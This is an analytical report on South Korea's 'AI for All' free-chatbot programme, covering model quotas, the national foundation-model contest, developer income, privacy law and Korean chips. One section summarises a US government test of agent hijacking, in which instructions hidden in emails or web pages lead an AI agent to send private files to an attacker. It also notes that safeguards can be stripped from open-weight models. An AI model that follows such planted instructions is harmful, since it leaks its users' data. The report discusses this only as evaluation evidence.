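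The trade argument is also weaker for AI for All than for Korean AI in general. The programme is mainly for people who use free chatbots, and they pay foreign companies nothing. Moving them to a Korean service saves no subscription fees, and Korea, rather than OpenAI or Google, then pays to answer their questions.

Korea would import less if paying subscribers cancelled, but the sums are modest. If 1.8 million people each pay 30,000 won a month, they spend about 650 billion won a year, or less than half a billion dollars. Even five times that amount would be only a small part of the knowledge-services deficit. The growth that worries Lee Seung-hyun would come from companies and their agents, and AI for All will affect that growth only if its Korean suppliers also win business customers.

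### The security of Chinese models

An open-weight model avoids the problem of June 2026 because its developer cannot switch off a copy that a Korean company has already downloaded. Lee Seung-hyun objects that such models can be unsafe in other ways, since anyone can remove their safeguards and it is hard to verify what their developers have put into the trained parameters.

Lee Seung-hyun's main evidence is a 2025 test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute. CAISI studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. An agent that follows them could send private files to the attacker. Lee says DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American models to follow the malicious instructions.

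This would be a serious weakness in an agent that handles benefit applications or bank payments. But the test measured how easily a model can be tricked, not whether its developer has secretly sabotaged it. The result is also at least eleven months old and concerns only one Chinese developer, and developers replace their models every few months. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, which is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the test but not a reason to dismiss it.

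Lee Seung-hyun's point about removing safeguards applies to every open-weight model, including Korean ones. The case for caution about Chinese models is therefore good when they run agents with access to sensitive systems, but much weaker when a company uses them to summarise public documents. Korea could reduce the risk by testing each foreign model before using it for important work, as Lee Seung-hyun recommends.

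### Language and values

Lee Seung-hyun also argues that models "think in English". The text a model learned from and the people who trained it shape what it treats as normal or right, and Koreans control neither. He cites an American executive order of July 2025 as an example of political influence. It required AI bought by the federal government to be ideologically neutral and attacked diversity programmes as destructive. The order shows that a government can use its buying power to press developers on values, but it concerns what American agencies buy, so it does not prove that ChatGPT gives Koreans different answers.

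The argument about language is somewhat weaker than it was, since about 24 million people use ChatGPT in Korea and evidently find its Korean good enough for ordinary purposes. The concern about values is harder to dismiss, especially for children and for questions about history or politics, but it is hard to measure.

Homegrown AI appeals to Koreans partly because of the history that Lee Kwang-suk recounts. In the 1980s, hobbyists and university computer clubs adapted imported computers to Korean writing and gave their programs away. In the late 1990s, the company behind the Korean word processor Arae-A Hangul was in financial trouble and planned to drop the program in return for investment from Microsoft, but a public campaign saved it.

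Lee Kwang-suk thinks it is reasonable to want models suited to Korean language and culture, but doubts that a large Korean company would necessarily provide them. Korean has regional dialects, its speakers differ by generation and class, and migrants bring other languages. A model trained on standard Korean could marginalize all of these as much as an American one. Someone would also have to decide which values count as Korean, and Lee Kwang-suk does not want technology officials and large companies to make that choice alone.

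AI for All partly meets this objection by offering three services that use several developers' models. But these all come from large companies or from developers those companies chose. Dialect speakers will benefit only if someone trains and tests the models for them.

### The case for buying AI abroad

Lee Seung-hyun says his critics are essentially asking why Korea doesn't just use American or Chinese AI. He accepts that American models perform better and that Chinese open-weight models are cheaper. The government has already spent more than 200 billion won on the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A Korean company that had to use a weaker or more expensive model would be at a disadvantage against foreign rivals free to choose the best one. Korea is extremely good at making memory chips, so it could use some of the income from selling them to buy AI, as countries do with most goods.

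The critics can also answer the fear of a cut-off, because a company can use several suppliers, keep a downloaded open-weight model in reserve, or buy from a developer outside the United States and China. 장 described how Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral AI are winning government and corporate customers who want an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Cohere can install its models on a customer's own servers, and its Asia-Pacific head told 장 that this gave customers control over their data and predictable costs. Such an arrangement could keep working after an American order like the one in June, and it would cost Korea far less than training its own models.

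This is a good answer for a cut-off of a few weeks, but it is less convincing over several years, because a downloaded model falls behind and its developer may keep the next version closed. Korea would then need people who could repair and improve the model themselves. Training Korean models is one way to keep such people, though adapting foreign models would also teach them a good deal. The case for buying abroad therefore refutes the idea that most Koreans should use Korean AI most of the time, but Korea still has reason to keep a few models of its own and the staff to maintain them.

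Ahn Kwang-seop (2026), an adjunct professor at Sejong University, objects in *소버린AI는?...'모델'보다 '공급망'을 봐야* that a national model is only the final product of a much longer supply chain. Ahn argues that what matters to governments and companies is whether the AI they use will still work tomorrow, which depends on how much of what they need to train, run, check and protect it is at home or in friendly countries. Korea sells memory and electrical equipment to the world's data centres but buys its own GPUs from Nvidia, so a Korean model alone would not make the country independent.

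Ahn is right about that, but a cutoff of models would take effect faster than a cutoff of chips. When the United States blocked Fable 5, Koreans lost it almost at once because it ran on someone else's servers. If Washington had blocked GPU sales instead, the chips already in Korean data centres could have kept working. A Korean model would therefore offer some protection in a short dispute, but a long one would expose the weakness Ahn describes. Ahn also warns that sovereign AI is politically attractive but very expensive.

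### Data rights at home

Lee Kwang-suk's main criticism is that talk of a foreign threat distracts Koreans from problems at home. In the Hankyoreh 21 column, Lee argues that large Korean companies have used "sovereign AI" to seek looser regulation and public money, and that its advocates from those companies have since taken senior government posts. Citizens appear in the policy mainly as a source of training data, and few people ask whether those citizens agreed to this or will share in the profits. Lee also warns about the electricity, water and land that the race to build data centres will use.

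The column appeared on 2 July, before the call for operators, but much of it applies to AI for All. Ha Jung-woo and Kim Yong-beom both expect user data to help improve Korean models. A free assistant could collect details about a person's health, debts and family, and the operators already hold a lot of information from running phone services and KakaoTalk. In the October poll, 53 percent named security and privacy among their complaints about AI in general.

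One advantage of a Korean service is that Korean regulators and courts can inspect and punish a company in Seoul more easily than one in California. But people benefit only if the authorities use those powers. Lee Kwang-suk's objection would be much weaker if operators asked for separate consent before training on conversations and gave people who refused the same free service. Without that choice, Koreans would depend on domestic companies that know more about them, instead of on foreign ones.

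### Would a free chatbot help in a cut-off?

Lee Seung-hyun wants government networks, banks, defence and major industries each to have a Korean model in reserve that could keep their systems working at a basic level if access to foreign models were cut off. He also wants public contracts to require that agencies can switch to another model at any time, and he wants Korea to be able to test foreign models itself before adopting them.

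AI for All would not do any of this directly, because its rules apply only to three consumer services. A bank that depends on Claude or Gemini would be just as exposed after 15 December as before.

The programme could help consumers much more directly. If Washington blocked ChatGPT, millions of Koreans would need another chatbot the same day. The three services could take in most current ChatGPT users if the operators can serve as many people in 2027 as they hope to. For most of those users, though, losing a chatbot for a few weeks would be an inconvenience rather than an emergency.

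The public-service agent may matter more in the long run. Once people use it to claim benefits or deal with the authorities, it becomes an important public system. Running it mainly on Korean models would avoid a new dependence on foreign AI. But the rules let operators partly use foreign models, so a foreign order could still disrupt the agent unless it could also work without them.

Banks and ministries would benefit indirectly if AI for All gave Korean developers enough income and experience to offer them a reliable backup. Lee Seung-hyun thinks most office work does not need the most powerful model, and he is probably right about tasks such as summarising documents or answering routine questions. Models like Mythos 5 would be the hardest to replace, because companies want them for cybersecurity work that weaker models cannot do. These are also the models a foreign government is most likely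 to withhold, and a popular Korean chatbot would do little to replace them.

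## What counts as a Korean model, and how much must operators use?

An independent model is a Korean model that meets the science ministry's criteria for independent development. It can follow a published foreign design, but its developer must train the parameters itself. Independent models must make up at least half of an operator's model use, and other companies' Korean models must make up at least 30 percent. The same use probably counts towards both quotas, so 50 percent Korean AI could be enough to meet them, although one newspaper put the minimum at 80 percent. Operators may use foreign models for a few difficult functions at their own expense.

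### The 50 and 30 percent rules

The 50 percent rule is about how a developer built its model, while the 30 percent rule is about which company built it. The ministry added the 30 percent rule to diversify the industry, according to 이 (2026), in *[현장] 흥행 여부가 성적표…한국형 챗GPT, 이용자 수로 평가한다*, a report on the July briefing for applicants.

An operator does not need a model of its own, although Nam wrote that operators must use both their own models and other companies'. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official, pointed out at the briefing that the 50 percent rule does not mention a company's own models, as 안 reported. A bidder could connect to another developer's model, download an open-weight one or negotiate the right to use one. Officials thought there was enough choice because SK Telecom, Upstage, LG AI Research and Motif Technologies were all releasing their latest models openly.

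Operators may use foreign models only for functions that are hard to build on Korean ones. 안's examples are difficult reasoning and multimodal work, such as interpreting images. The state will not support this use, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao, Join National Free*. Using foreign models too much could also count against an operator in evaluations. 박 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망* that bids with a higher share of Korean models were to score better from the start.

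### Does the 30 percent count towards the 50?

Park wrote that the guide for applicants set a minimum of 80 percent Korean models, which is the sum of the two quotas. But Lee Jong-geun's answer at the same briefing suggests that the same use can count towards both quotas. He said that a company without its own model could take half of its use from other companies' independent models, and would then naturally meet the 30 percent rule too.

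이 quotes Gong Jin-ho, who heads the ministry's AI policy planning division, as saying that many people wrongly took the rules to mean that operators could use foreign models for up to 20 percent. He said operators should use Korean models first and foreign ones as little as possible. He was rejecting a 20 percent allowance, which does not settle whether the Korean minimum is 50 or 80 percent.

If a service produces 100 units of output, and the operator's own model and all the outside Korean models are independent, the two readings give these limits.

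| Units out of 100 | If the quotas overlap | If the quotas add up |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum from Korean models in total | 50 | 80 |
| Minimum from outside Korean models | 30 | 30 |
| Maximum from the operator's own model | 70 | 70 |
| Remaining once both quotas are met | 50 | 20 |

If the quotas overlap, SK Telecom could meet both with 20 units from A.X K2 and 30 from Upstage. If they are separate, it would need 50 units from A.X K2 and 30 from Upstage. The remaining units could also come from Korean models, and under Gong's instruction most of them should.

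The overlapping reading is more likely, because it follows from an official's direct answer to a question about the quotas. 박 and Lee Jong-geun could both be right if the guide also sets an overall minimum of 80 percent for Korean models, but 이, 안 and The Asia Business Daily mention only the 50 and 30 percent requirements. The difference matters mainly for dependence on foreign AI, because Upstage, LG and Motif would get at least 30 units between them from SK Telecom under either reading.

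For KT and Kakao, whether their own models count as independent may matter more than how the ministry adds up the percentages. If Kakao's Kanana did not qualify, none of its output would count towards the 50 percent rule, and Kakao would need at least 50 units from other companies' models, even if the quotas overlap.

### What the percentages measure

The Asia Business Daily described the 30 percent rule as applying to "the models used", which sounds like a count of models. Counting models would make the rule almost meaningless, because two of the three models KT has listed come from other companies. KT would reach 67 percent even if its own model answered nearly every question.

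At the briefing, officials favoured measuring output tokens, the text a model produces. 이 called this the most likely method, while 안 quoted Lee Jong-geun as saying the ministry was still considering it.

Counting output tokens instead of requests would close an obvious loophole. An operator might receive 100 requests and send 30 of them to outside models. If those 30 are greetings and weather questions with answers of 100 tokens each, and its own model writes 70 answers of 1,000 tokens, outside models produce about 4 percent of the output. If the 30 outside answers are 1,000 tokens each and the other 70 are 100 tokens each, the outside share is about 81 percent. Under a count of requests, the operator would meet the 30 percent rule in both cases.

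Output tokens are still an imperfect measure. A foreign model could read a 50-page contract and return a one-line answer, doing a lot of work but adding very little to the count. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this hidden text is often much longer than the answer. The ministry would have to decide whether to count it, and the decision could change the shares considerably.

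### What makes a model independent

Lee Jong-geun gave training "from scratch" as an example of the ministry's criteria. This means starting with random parameters and training them on a huge amount of text. It is much cheaper to download an open-weight model, which already handles language well, and fine-tune it by training it a little more on Korean. But a fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify as independent, even if a Korean company did the work.

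The ministry explained its position more fully in January 2026, when it announced the first results of the Independent AI Foundation Model project. Developers could use open-source technology, but they had to reset the parameters and do the training themselves. So they can borrow published code and a model's architecture (the plan of its layers and how they connect), but they cannot reuse trained parameters as they are, even for a single component.

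Upstage's 2023 model SOLAR 10.7B, which first made the company well known, would fail the ministry's test today because it started from the trained parameters of a model by France's Mistral AI. For the government's contest, Upstage trained a new model, Solar Open, from scratch.

The ministry's test is sensible if the aim is for Korea to be able to build a model, but stricter than necessary if the aim is only to keep AI services running if foreign access is cut off, because a downloaded foreign model would keep working.

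A developer could also pass the test with a new model trained on millions of answers from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The developer would have trained every parameter itself, but much of the model's ability would come from a foreign model. The ministry would have to inspect the training data to detect this, since the parameters alone would not prove it.

### How the contest chose its models

The Independent AI Foundation Model project supplies most of the models that will meet the quotas in AI for All. On 4 August 2025 the ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI, the AI subsidiary of the games company NCSoft. The Korea Times (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* that the aim was to develop competitive models with "purely domestic technology".

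The winners received GPUs, data and help with hiring researchers, and the ministry planned to drop one team every six months. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported that judges gave high scores for developing models in-house and releasing them openly. KT and Kakao failed at the presentation stage, the Electronic Times reported on 9 August 2026. They are two of the three companies now leading AI for All, but they never got into the contest that was meant to produce its models.

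#### The dispute over borrowed components

In January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its Solar Open model from one by China's Zhipu AI, because a small set of parameters looked nearly identical in both. Upstage presented its training records at a public meeting the next day. These parameters tend to look alike even in unrelated models, and Ko later apologised.

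Naver's model used a vision encoder with trained parameters from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts an image into numbers that a language model can process. Naver argued that it had built the core of the model itself and had chosen a proven encoder for practical reasons. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver for failing to meet the independence criteria, and NC AI because of its score.

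Nam said the problem with Naver's model was "data independence", but the public dispute was mainly about the encoder. Nam also noted that Naver was not excluded for lack of technical ability.

The decision was defensible under the ministry's test, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the rules of AI for All. Naver lost its place in the contest for putting a Chinese image component inside its model, but an AI for All operator may send images to an entirely foreign model if Korean models cannot easily do the job and the operator pays for it. There is some reason for the difference, because the contest tests whether a team can build a whole model, while AI for All needs a working service by December.

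#### A fourth team joins, then drops out

With two teams gone, the ministry added Motif Technologies in February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*. "Dokpamo" is the Korean abbreviation for the project. Motif had until the end of July to finish its model, a month longer than the others, so that every team would have the same total development time. The ministry also planned to split the independence criterion into more detailed parts for the next evaluation.

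The results came on 18 August. Upstage, SK Telecom and LG AI Research advanced and Motif did not, Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported. Motif had done very well in benchmark tests, but vice minister Ryu Je-myeong said its model had scored lower than the others on usability and practical usefulness, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*.

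Motif objected to the result. Lee Seung-hyun gives the full scores in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), another of his ZDNet Korea columns. The ministry had published them without notice on the evening of 27 August. SK Telecom scored 70.6 points, Upstage 69.9, LG AI Research 69.0 and Motif 65.8. The three teams that advanced were within 1.6 points of each other, and Motif was 3.2 points behind LG.

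Benchmarks accounted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' judgement for 25, according to *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026). Several specialists 서 consulted thought the usability criterion was too vague. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, said companies needed specific targets in advance so that they could prepare and accept the outcome. Lee Seung-hyun wanted the ministry to measure things like response time and the cost of running a model rather than rely on impressions.

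Park Seung-hee, an executive at the Korean company Nara Knowledge Information, said usability also depends on a model's interface and the tools connected to it. SK Telecom and KT will build their own interfaces around Motif 3 for AI for All, so users may find the model easier to use there than the contest's testers did. The ministry selected both companies' bids the day after the scores came out, which gave Motif two large customers even though it had lost its place in the contest.

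Ahn Kwang-seop, whose supply-chain argument appeared earlier, told 서 that what happened to the eliminated teams over the next six months would show whether the government really wanted to build an industry. For Motif, AI for All is a chance to keep its model in use, but it does not replace the GPUs the company needs to train the next one.

#### Will the project continue?

The ministry was discussing whether to reorganise the project even as it announced the August results. Officials feared that Korean models were falling behind the best foreign ones. They doubted that GPUs should be split among several teams, and might instead put everything into one large model, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026).

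In late September, news reports went further, saying the project was heading for abolition. Bae replied on 29 September that it would continue and that Korea would also try to build frontier AI, meaning models that compete with the best in the world, Lee Seung-hyun reported the next day. Bae's answer makes abolition unlikely in the near term, but the number of teams could still be cut. Some reduction seems probable because a frontier model would need so much computing power.

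Concentrating support on one model would create a problem for AI for All. If SK Telecom won all the support, it would still need other companies' models for at least 30 percent of its service. Upstage, LG and Motif would have to keep those models competitive using their own money and customer revenue. The existing models would still work if the project ended, but they would gradually become outdated.

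### Which models the operators will use

The three operators have listed eight models between them. *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation Emerge as Final Winners of "AI for Everyone"* (Han, 2026) gives the same selection as Nam. The table also shows how each developer did in the contest.

| Model | Developer | Operators using it | Developer's latest contest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | SK Telecom | Advanced, August 2026 |
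| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | SK Telecom, Kakao | Advanced, August 2026 |
| EXAONE | LG AI Research | Kakao | Advanced, August 2026 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | SK Telecom | Advanced, August 2026 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | KT | Advanced, August 2026 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | SK Telecom, KT | Eliminated, August 2026 |
| Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | KT | KT | Not selected, 2025 |
| Kanana | Kakao | Kakao | Not selected, 2025 |

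SK Telecom is in the strongest position, because its own model advanced in the contest and it can also use three other developers' models. KT and Kakao have no contest result to support their models, Mi:dm and Kanana, but these could still pass the independence test. Lee Jong-geun said in July that a model eliminated from the contest could still count if it met criteria such as training from scratch. The same reasoning should apply to companies that never got into the contest.

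Motif 3 has a good claim to count as independent, since Ryu attributed its elimination to usability. The status of Solar Pro 4 and EXAONE is less certain than the table may suggest. The criteria apply to each model individually, so a developer's success in the contest does not automatically qualify all its models.

Companies in the same consortium must be able to count as outside suppliers. Otherwise KT and Kakao would have no outside models, because all of theirs come from members of their own consortiums. The rule requires every operator to send some of its demand to outside suppliers, but it does not require an operator to spread that demand among several developers, so Kakao can meet the whole 30 percent with LG's models.

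### How the ministry plans to check

During selection, the ministry planned to judge the design of each bidder's routing software, which decides which model answers a request. It typically sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model. Once the services are running, officials intend to check how much each model is actually used through logs, the automatic records of what each model did, 이 reported.

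Logs are a reasonable basis for checking compliance because operators need to record token use anyway to manage their costs. But the operators produce these records themselves, so the ministry or NIPA would need a way to confirm that they are complete. If an operator pays another company to run a model, inspectors could compare the logs with the bills. This would not work for an open-weight model on the operator's own servers, because no outside developer would see how much the operator used it.

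Neither 이 nor 안 mentions how often the ministry will check compliance, what period the percentages cover or what penalty an operator faces for missing a quota. If the ministry averages use over a year, an operator could rely heavily on foreign models during the launch and make up the Korean share later.

The annual evaluation will also give operators mixed incentives. Officials said that the number of users would be the main measure of success and that they might replace an operator that had very few. If Korean models handled difficult questions badly, an operator would be tempted to send more of them to a foreign model, even without state support. Publishing each operator's shares regularly would make this easier to spot, and would show Upstage, LG and Motif how much of the promised demand they were getting.

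## How is guaranteed demand supposed to sustain Korean AI developers?

The government guarantees Korean models a share of AI for All's usage, but it cannot guarantee that people will use the services. If they do, developers could gain income, records of real conversations, experience serving millions of people, and a customer they can cite to foreign buyers. Korean chip designers would have a place to test their products. The income from ordinary chat will probably be small, and most of the data and experience will go to the operators first. SK Telecom, which is both an operator and a leading developer, therefore stands to gain more than Upstage or Motif Technologies.

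### A guaranteed share of an unknown total

Korea has mostly supported AI developers with chips, data and help with hiring. 장 described AI for All as a different kind of support, in which the state provides users and Korean models get large-scale practice serving them. A company can use free GPUs to train a model that nobody wants, whereas a model in AI for All has to answer real users' questions every day. GPU support is more predictable, though, because a developer knows how many GPUs it will get.

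The quotas fix only proportions. If the services produce 100 trillion tokens in a year, Korean models from outside developers must supply at least 30 trillion of them. If the services produce only 1 trillion, the minimum falls to 0.3 trillion. The quotas also don't protect any particular developer, since SK Telecom could drop Upstage and give its whole share to LG AI Research.

State support will also depend on use. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the science ministry, told the September kickoff meeting that the government should see by about March 2027 which services people use most. It will probably give those services more GPUs, according to *SKT, Kakao, and KTCorporation to Simultaneously Launch 'AI for Everyone' Service* (Han and Shin, 2026). A popular service could then take on more users, while an unpopular one and its developers would fall further behind. Upstage, Motif and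 LG AI Research each supply two services, which gives them some protection if one operator fails, but not if the public ignores all three services.

### How the ministry scored the bids

Because the plan depends on people using the chatbot, the ministry chose operators largely for their ability to attract users. A written review covered the bidders' models, services and plans for GPUs and infrastructure, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. The bidders then gave presentations, including videos of their prototypes, which the ministry scored out of 100.

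| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Convenience, and plans for winning and keeping users | 50 |
| Quality and stability of the service | 30 |
| Contribution to the Korean AI industry | 20 |

ZDNet Korea thought this scoring favoured companies that already had large telecoms networks or platforms, and all three winners did. The scoring was reasonable for a programme that relies on demand, because developers earn nothing from even an excellent model if nobody uses the app it is in.

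The drawback for developers is that they now depend on another company to reach the public. Upstage could greatly improve its model and still lose users because KT's app was slow or confusing. It could also benefit from an app as convenient as KakaoTalk without having helped build it, but only if an operator with that kind of reach chose its model.

### Who pays for an outside model?

The state supports the operators with GPUs and, from 2027, money. The operators make their own arrangements with developers. 안 reported that they can connect to another company's model through an API (which lets one company's software send requests to another's), download an open-weight copy or negotiate the right to use the model.

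The 30 percent rule guarantees that operators use outside models, but not that they pay for them. Developers would normally be paid for every token only when operators use their API. An operator that downloads a copy of the model can count its output towards the 30 percent rule and, depending on the licence, may owe the developer nothing. This is a serious gap in the plan to sustain developers, because the companies that supply the outside models have been releasing their latest ones openly.

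Upstage, Motif and LG AI Research probably have agreements with the operators, since they are members of the consortia and an operator would want their help when something goes wrong. None of the operators appears to have published the terms of these agreements. Each consortium is due to receive 10 billion won in 2027 for building systems and working with its members, so some public money could reach developers as a fixed fee even if few people use the service.

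The price also depends on who supplies the GPUs. A developer that answers requests on its own servers has to charge enough to cover chips and electricity. If KT runs Upstage's model on state-funded GPUs, it needs only the model and some technical support from Upstage, so it will expect to pay less. Upstage's costs would also be lower, so it could make a similar profit from a smaller fee.

KT looks like the best customer for outside developers. Lee Jin-hyung, who leads the project at KT, said at the kickoff that KT would use seven models, five of them for general answers. Upstage's would be a major part of the core of the service, and models from the software company Saltlux would run the public-service agents. Kakao plans to rely mainly on its own model and LG's, while SK Telecom was considering combining about three models.

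Kim Ji-hoon, who heads SK Telecom's AI business, also said that under the government's guidelines no single model could supply more than half of the output. If the ministry enforces that limit, outside developers could supply more than the 30 percent minimum. An operator that used one model of its own and no foreign ones would have to get at least half of its output from Korean competitors' models.

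### What could an outside developer earn?

With a contract that pays for each token, a developer's income would be:

*yearly income = daily users × tokens per user per day × 365 × developer's share × price per token*

If 10 million people each used 2,000 tokens a day on the services, enough for a few fairly short answers, they would use 7.3 trillion tokens a year. An outside developer with a 30 percent share that charged $0.50 per million tokens would earn about $1.1 million a year. If agents raised use to 50,000 tokens per person a day, it would earn about $27 million.

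All of these inputs are assumptions. The price is a round number rather than one from a Korean contract, so the table below also includes $2. Ten million daily users is generous, since *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표* (박, 2026) reports a target of at least 10 million monthly users. If the average monthly user used the chatbot on six days out of 30, that target would mean only 2 million users a day.

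Whether these sums could sustain a developer depends partly on what training costs. The ministry expects to spend about 170 billion won on leasing around 2,000 B200 GPUs in 2027, or about 85 million won per chip for the year. At that price, a developer would pay 42.5 billion won (about $29 million, assuming 1,450 won to the dollar) to use 1,000 chips for six months, the planned interval between rounds of the Independent AI Foundation Model project. A training run might need more or fewer chips, and the developer would also have to pay for researchers, data and failed experiments.

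| Daily users | Tokens per user per day | Price per million tokens | Developer's yearly income | How long it would pay for 1,000 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2,000 | $0.50 | $0.2 million | 1 day |
| 10 million | 2,000 | $0.50 | $1.1 million | 1 week |
| 10 million | 2,000 | $2.00 | $4.4 million | 4 weeks |
| 2 million | 50,000 | $0.50 | $5.5 million | 5 weeks |
| 10 million | 50,000 | $0.50 | $27 million | 24 weeks |
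| 10 million | 50,000 | $2.00 | $110 million | 97 weeks |

Ordinary chat would bring in far too little to pay for a new model, even at the higher price. Agents could raise revenue substantially. Keeping 1,000 B200s running all year at $0.50 per million tokens would take 10 million daily users, each using about 107,000 tokens a day.

The agent rows probably overstate the prospects, because an agent reads far more text than it writes and developers usually charge less for text a model reads. The table also shows income before the cost of running the model, and it counts the whole 30 percent as going to one developer. In SK Telecom's service, three outside developers may have to share it.

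Public support for training is much larger than most of these sums. The news site Wikitree put the whole Independent AI Foundation Model project at 530 billion won. AI for All is therefore unlikely to replace that support in 2027, but it could matter to a small company like Motif, where a few billion won might pay a good research team.

### Would conversations and errors reach the developers?

Real use also shows developers what their models get wrong, and millions of users will find mistakes that a small team of testers would miss. Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition member of the National Assembly, gave an example in October of an AI that wrongly explains how to claim the basic pension. A developer that learned of this mistake could add correct examples to its training data and test the next version on the same question.

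정 (2026), in *[ET시선] '모두의 AI'는 국민이 만든다*, argued that the success of AI for All depends on how actively people use it and report errors. The column cited ChatGPT, which made frequent factual and arithmetical mistakes at first and improved with feedback from users around the world. Feedback helped, but OpenAI also trained much more powerful models over the same period, and Korean developers would need both user feedback and better models.

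The operators will have these records first. Lee Jong-geun said an operator could use people's data to improve its service if they agreed, or if it removed or disguised the personal details. That is fairly simple when SK Telecom wants to improve its own model, A.X K2, but more complicated when the model belongs to someone else.

Korean law does not always require separate consent to train AI on users' conversations. In a column published by 방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, Hwang Hye-jin, a lawyer at the firm DLG, explained that a company may use conversations to improve its own AI service if this is reasonably related to the reason it collected them. The company must also consider whether users would expect such use and whether it would unfairly harm them. The privacy regulator's guidance for 2026 gives this case as an example. A company can strengthen its position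 by clearly telling users about the use, letting them opt out and filtering out details such as phone and account numbers.

An outside developer cannot simply rely on the same exception. On 4 December, the Korea Internet & Security Agency published an analysis by Cho Su-yeong, a law professor at Sookmyung Women's University, and 최 reported its main points. An AI supplier that summarises a customer's message for another company is working on that company's behalf. If the supplier keeps the message and trains its own model on it, this may legally count as giving personal data to a third party, which requires the customer's consent or another legal basis.

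Suppose SK Telecom sends a question to Upstage through an API. Upstage can answer it, but may break the law if it trains its Solar model on the conversation without a legal basis. The cheapest way for an operator to meet the 30 percent rule is to run a downloaded copy of a model on its own servers. If SK Telecom does this with Solar, Upstage never receives the conversation.

Pseudonymised data is the most promising way round this. A company can replace the details that identify people and then use the data for scientific research without their consent. According to Hwang, such research can include developing AI, even for a new service. The company must keep the information that could reveal people's identities separate, restrict access to it and maintain records. An operator could probably share pseudonymised conversations with Upstage or Motif on this basis. But free-form conversations are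 hard to pseudonymise, because people mention their employer, illness and neighbourhood, which together may identify them.

From 9 March 2027, a new exception will let companies use personal data they have lawfully collected to develop or improve AI with the privacy regulator's approval, even if they collected it for another purpose and have not disguised it. They will have to show that disguised data would not work well enough, that the project has a public or similar benefit, and that the risk of unfair harm is very low.

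On 23 November, the regulator published a draft decree with further conditions. According to Segye Ilbo, companies would have to name someone responsible for the data and destroy it once they no longer needed it. The newspaper reported a day later that they would also have to assess the risks in advance if a project seriously threatened privacy.

This exception could be useful for SK Telecom's telephone service. Disguising a voice can destroy the features a speech model needs to learn from, and this is one of the problems the exception is meant to solve. The exception helps the company that collected the recordings, but it is less clear whether that company could pass them to an outside developer. The regulator will also have to approve each use, so developers are unlikely to get a steady flow of raw conversations in the spring.

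Operators could report many errors to developers without sharing any conversations. Kakao could tell LG AI Research that EXAONE keeps giving the wrong age for a benefit, and LG could write its own test questions. Someone would first have to trace the mistake to the right model. The ministry told Kim Jang-gyeom in writing that it would discuss terms of service under which the companies receive reports of harm, investigate them and handle compensation, iNews24 reported on 6 November. The ministry was also considering how users could obtain records of their own use. Both measures would help people who had received bad advice, and developers could learn from the investigations if the operators pass on the findings.

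### Experience of serving millions of people

Korean companies have less experience than the global technology giants at running large services, even where their models are good enough, as 이승현 of Liner told 장. A model that works well for a thousand testers can become slow or expensive when millions use it at once. The company running it has to decide how many requests each chip should handle at a time, which questions a cheaper model can answer, and what to do when a server fails.

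People learn this by doing it, so the benefit goes mainly to whoever runs the model. Among the developers, SK Telecom should gain the most. Its first user target for AI for All is more than four times the number of people who now use its chatbot, A.dot. Its engineers could see how A.X K2 behaved under heavy use and ask the team training the next version to make it faster or cheaper to run.

KT plans to run several companies' models through its Token Factory platform, according to Financial News' *AI for All to Launch This Year* (2026). The platform connects Korean models with GPUs and NPUs and sends each request to a suitable model. Two infrastructure companies in KT's consortium, Lablup and VESSL AI, will help it use GPUs efficiently. All three companies will learn a good deal about operating the service. Upstage will learn less if KT runs its model without sharing detailed measurements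 or having Upstage's engineers work on the system.

Nobody pays a developer directly for this experience, but it becomes valuable when the developer can run its model more cheaply for other customers or promise a bank that the service will stay up during a busy period. Lee Jin-hyung said KT wanted to use Token Factory to support the continued development of start-ups' models, including Upstage's. The plan is encouraging, but it is not a published obligation.

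Smaller companies may benefit by building agents instead of foundation models. Kakao plans a marketplace where Korean AI companies can build, test and distribute specialised agents. A company whose agent became popular with owners of small shops, for example, would learn directly what customers want. The agent would also increase demand for the underlying model, because agents use so many tokens.

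### Trials for Korean chips

AI for All could also provide the first very large consumer workload for Korean NPUs. Lee Jin-hyung said that chips from KT's partner Rebellions had performed impressively when KT tested them with Korean models. KT has adapted its own model, Mi:dm, to run on Korean NPUs.

KT may split the work on a single answer between GPUs and NPUs. A model first processes the user's whole question (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding). Prefill needs a lot of calculation at once, while decoding depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory. Running each step on the chip best suited to it can save money, unless moving data between the chips cancels out the savings.

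The rules set a minimum share for Korean models but not for Korean chips. Kim Myeong-seon, an official at NIPA, said in July that a bidder that included Korean chip companies could expect credit under the criterion for contributing to the industry. That criterion carried only 20 points, and chips were one way to earn them. The ministry supports NPUs through separate policies and budget.

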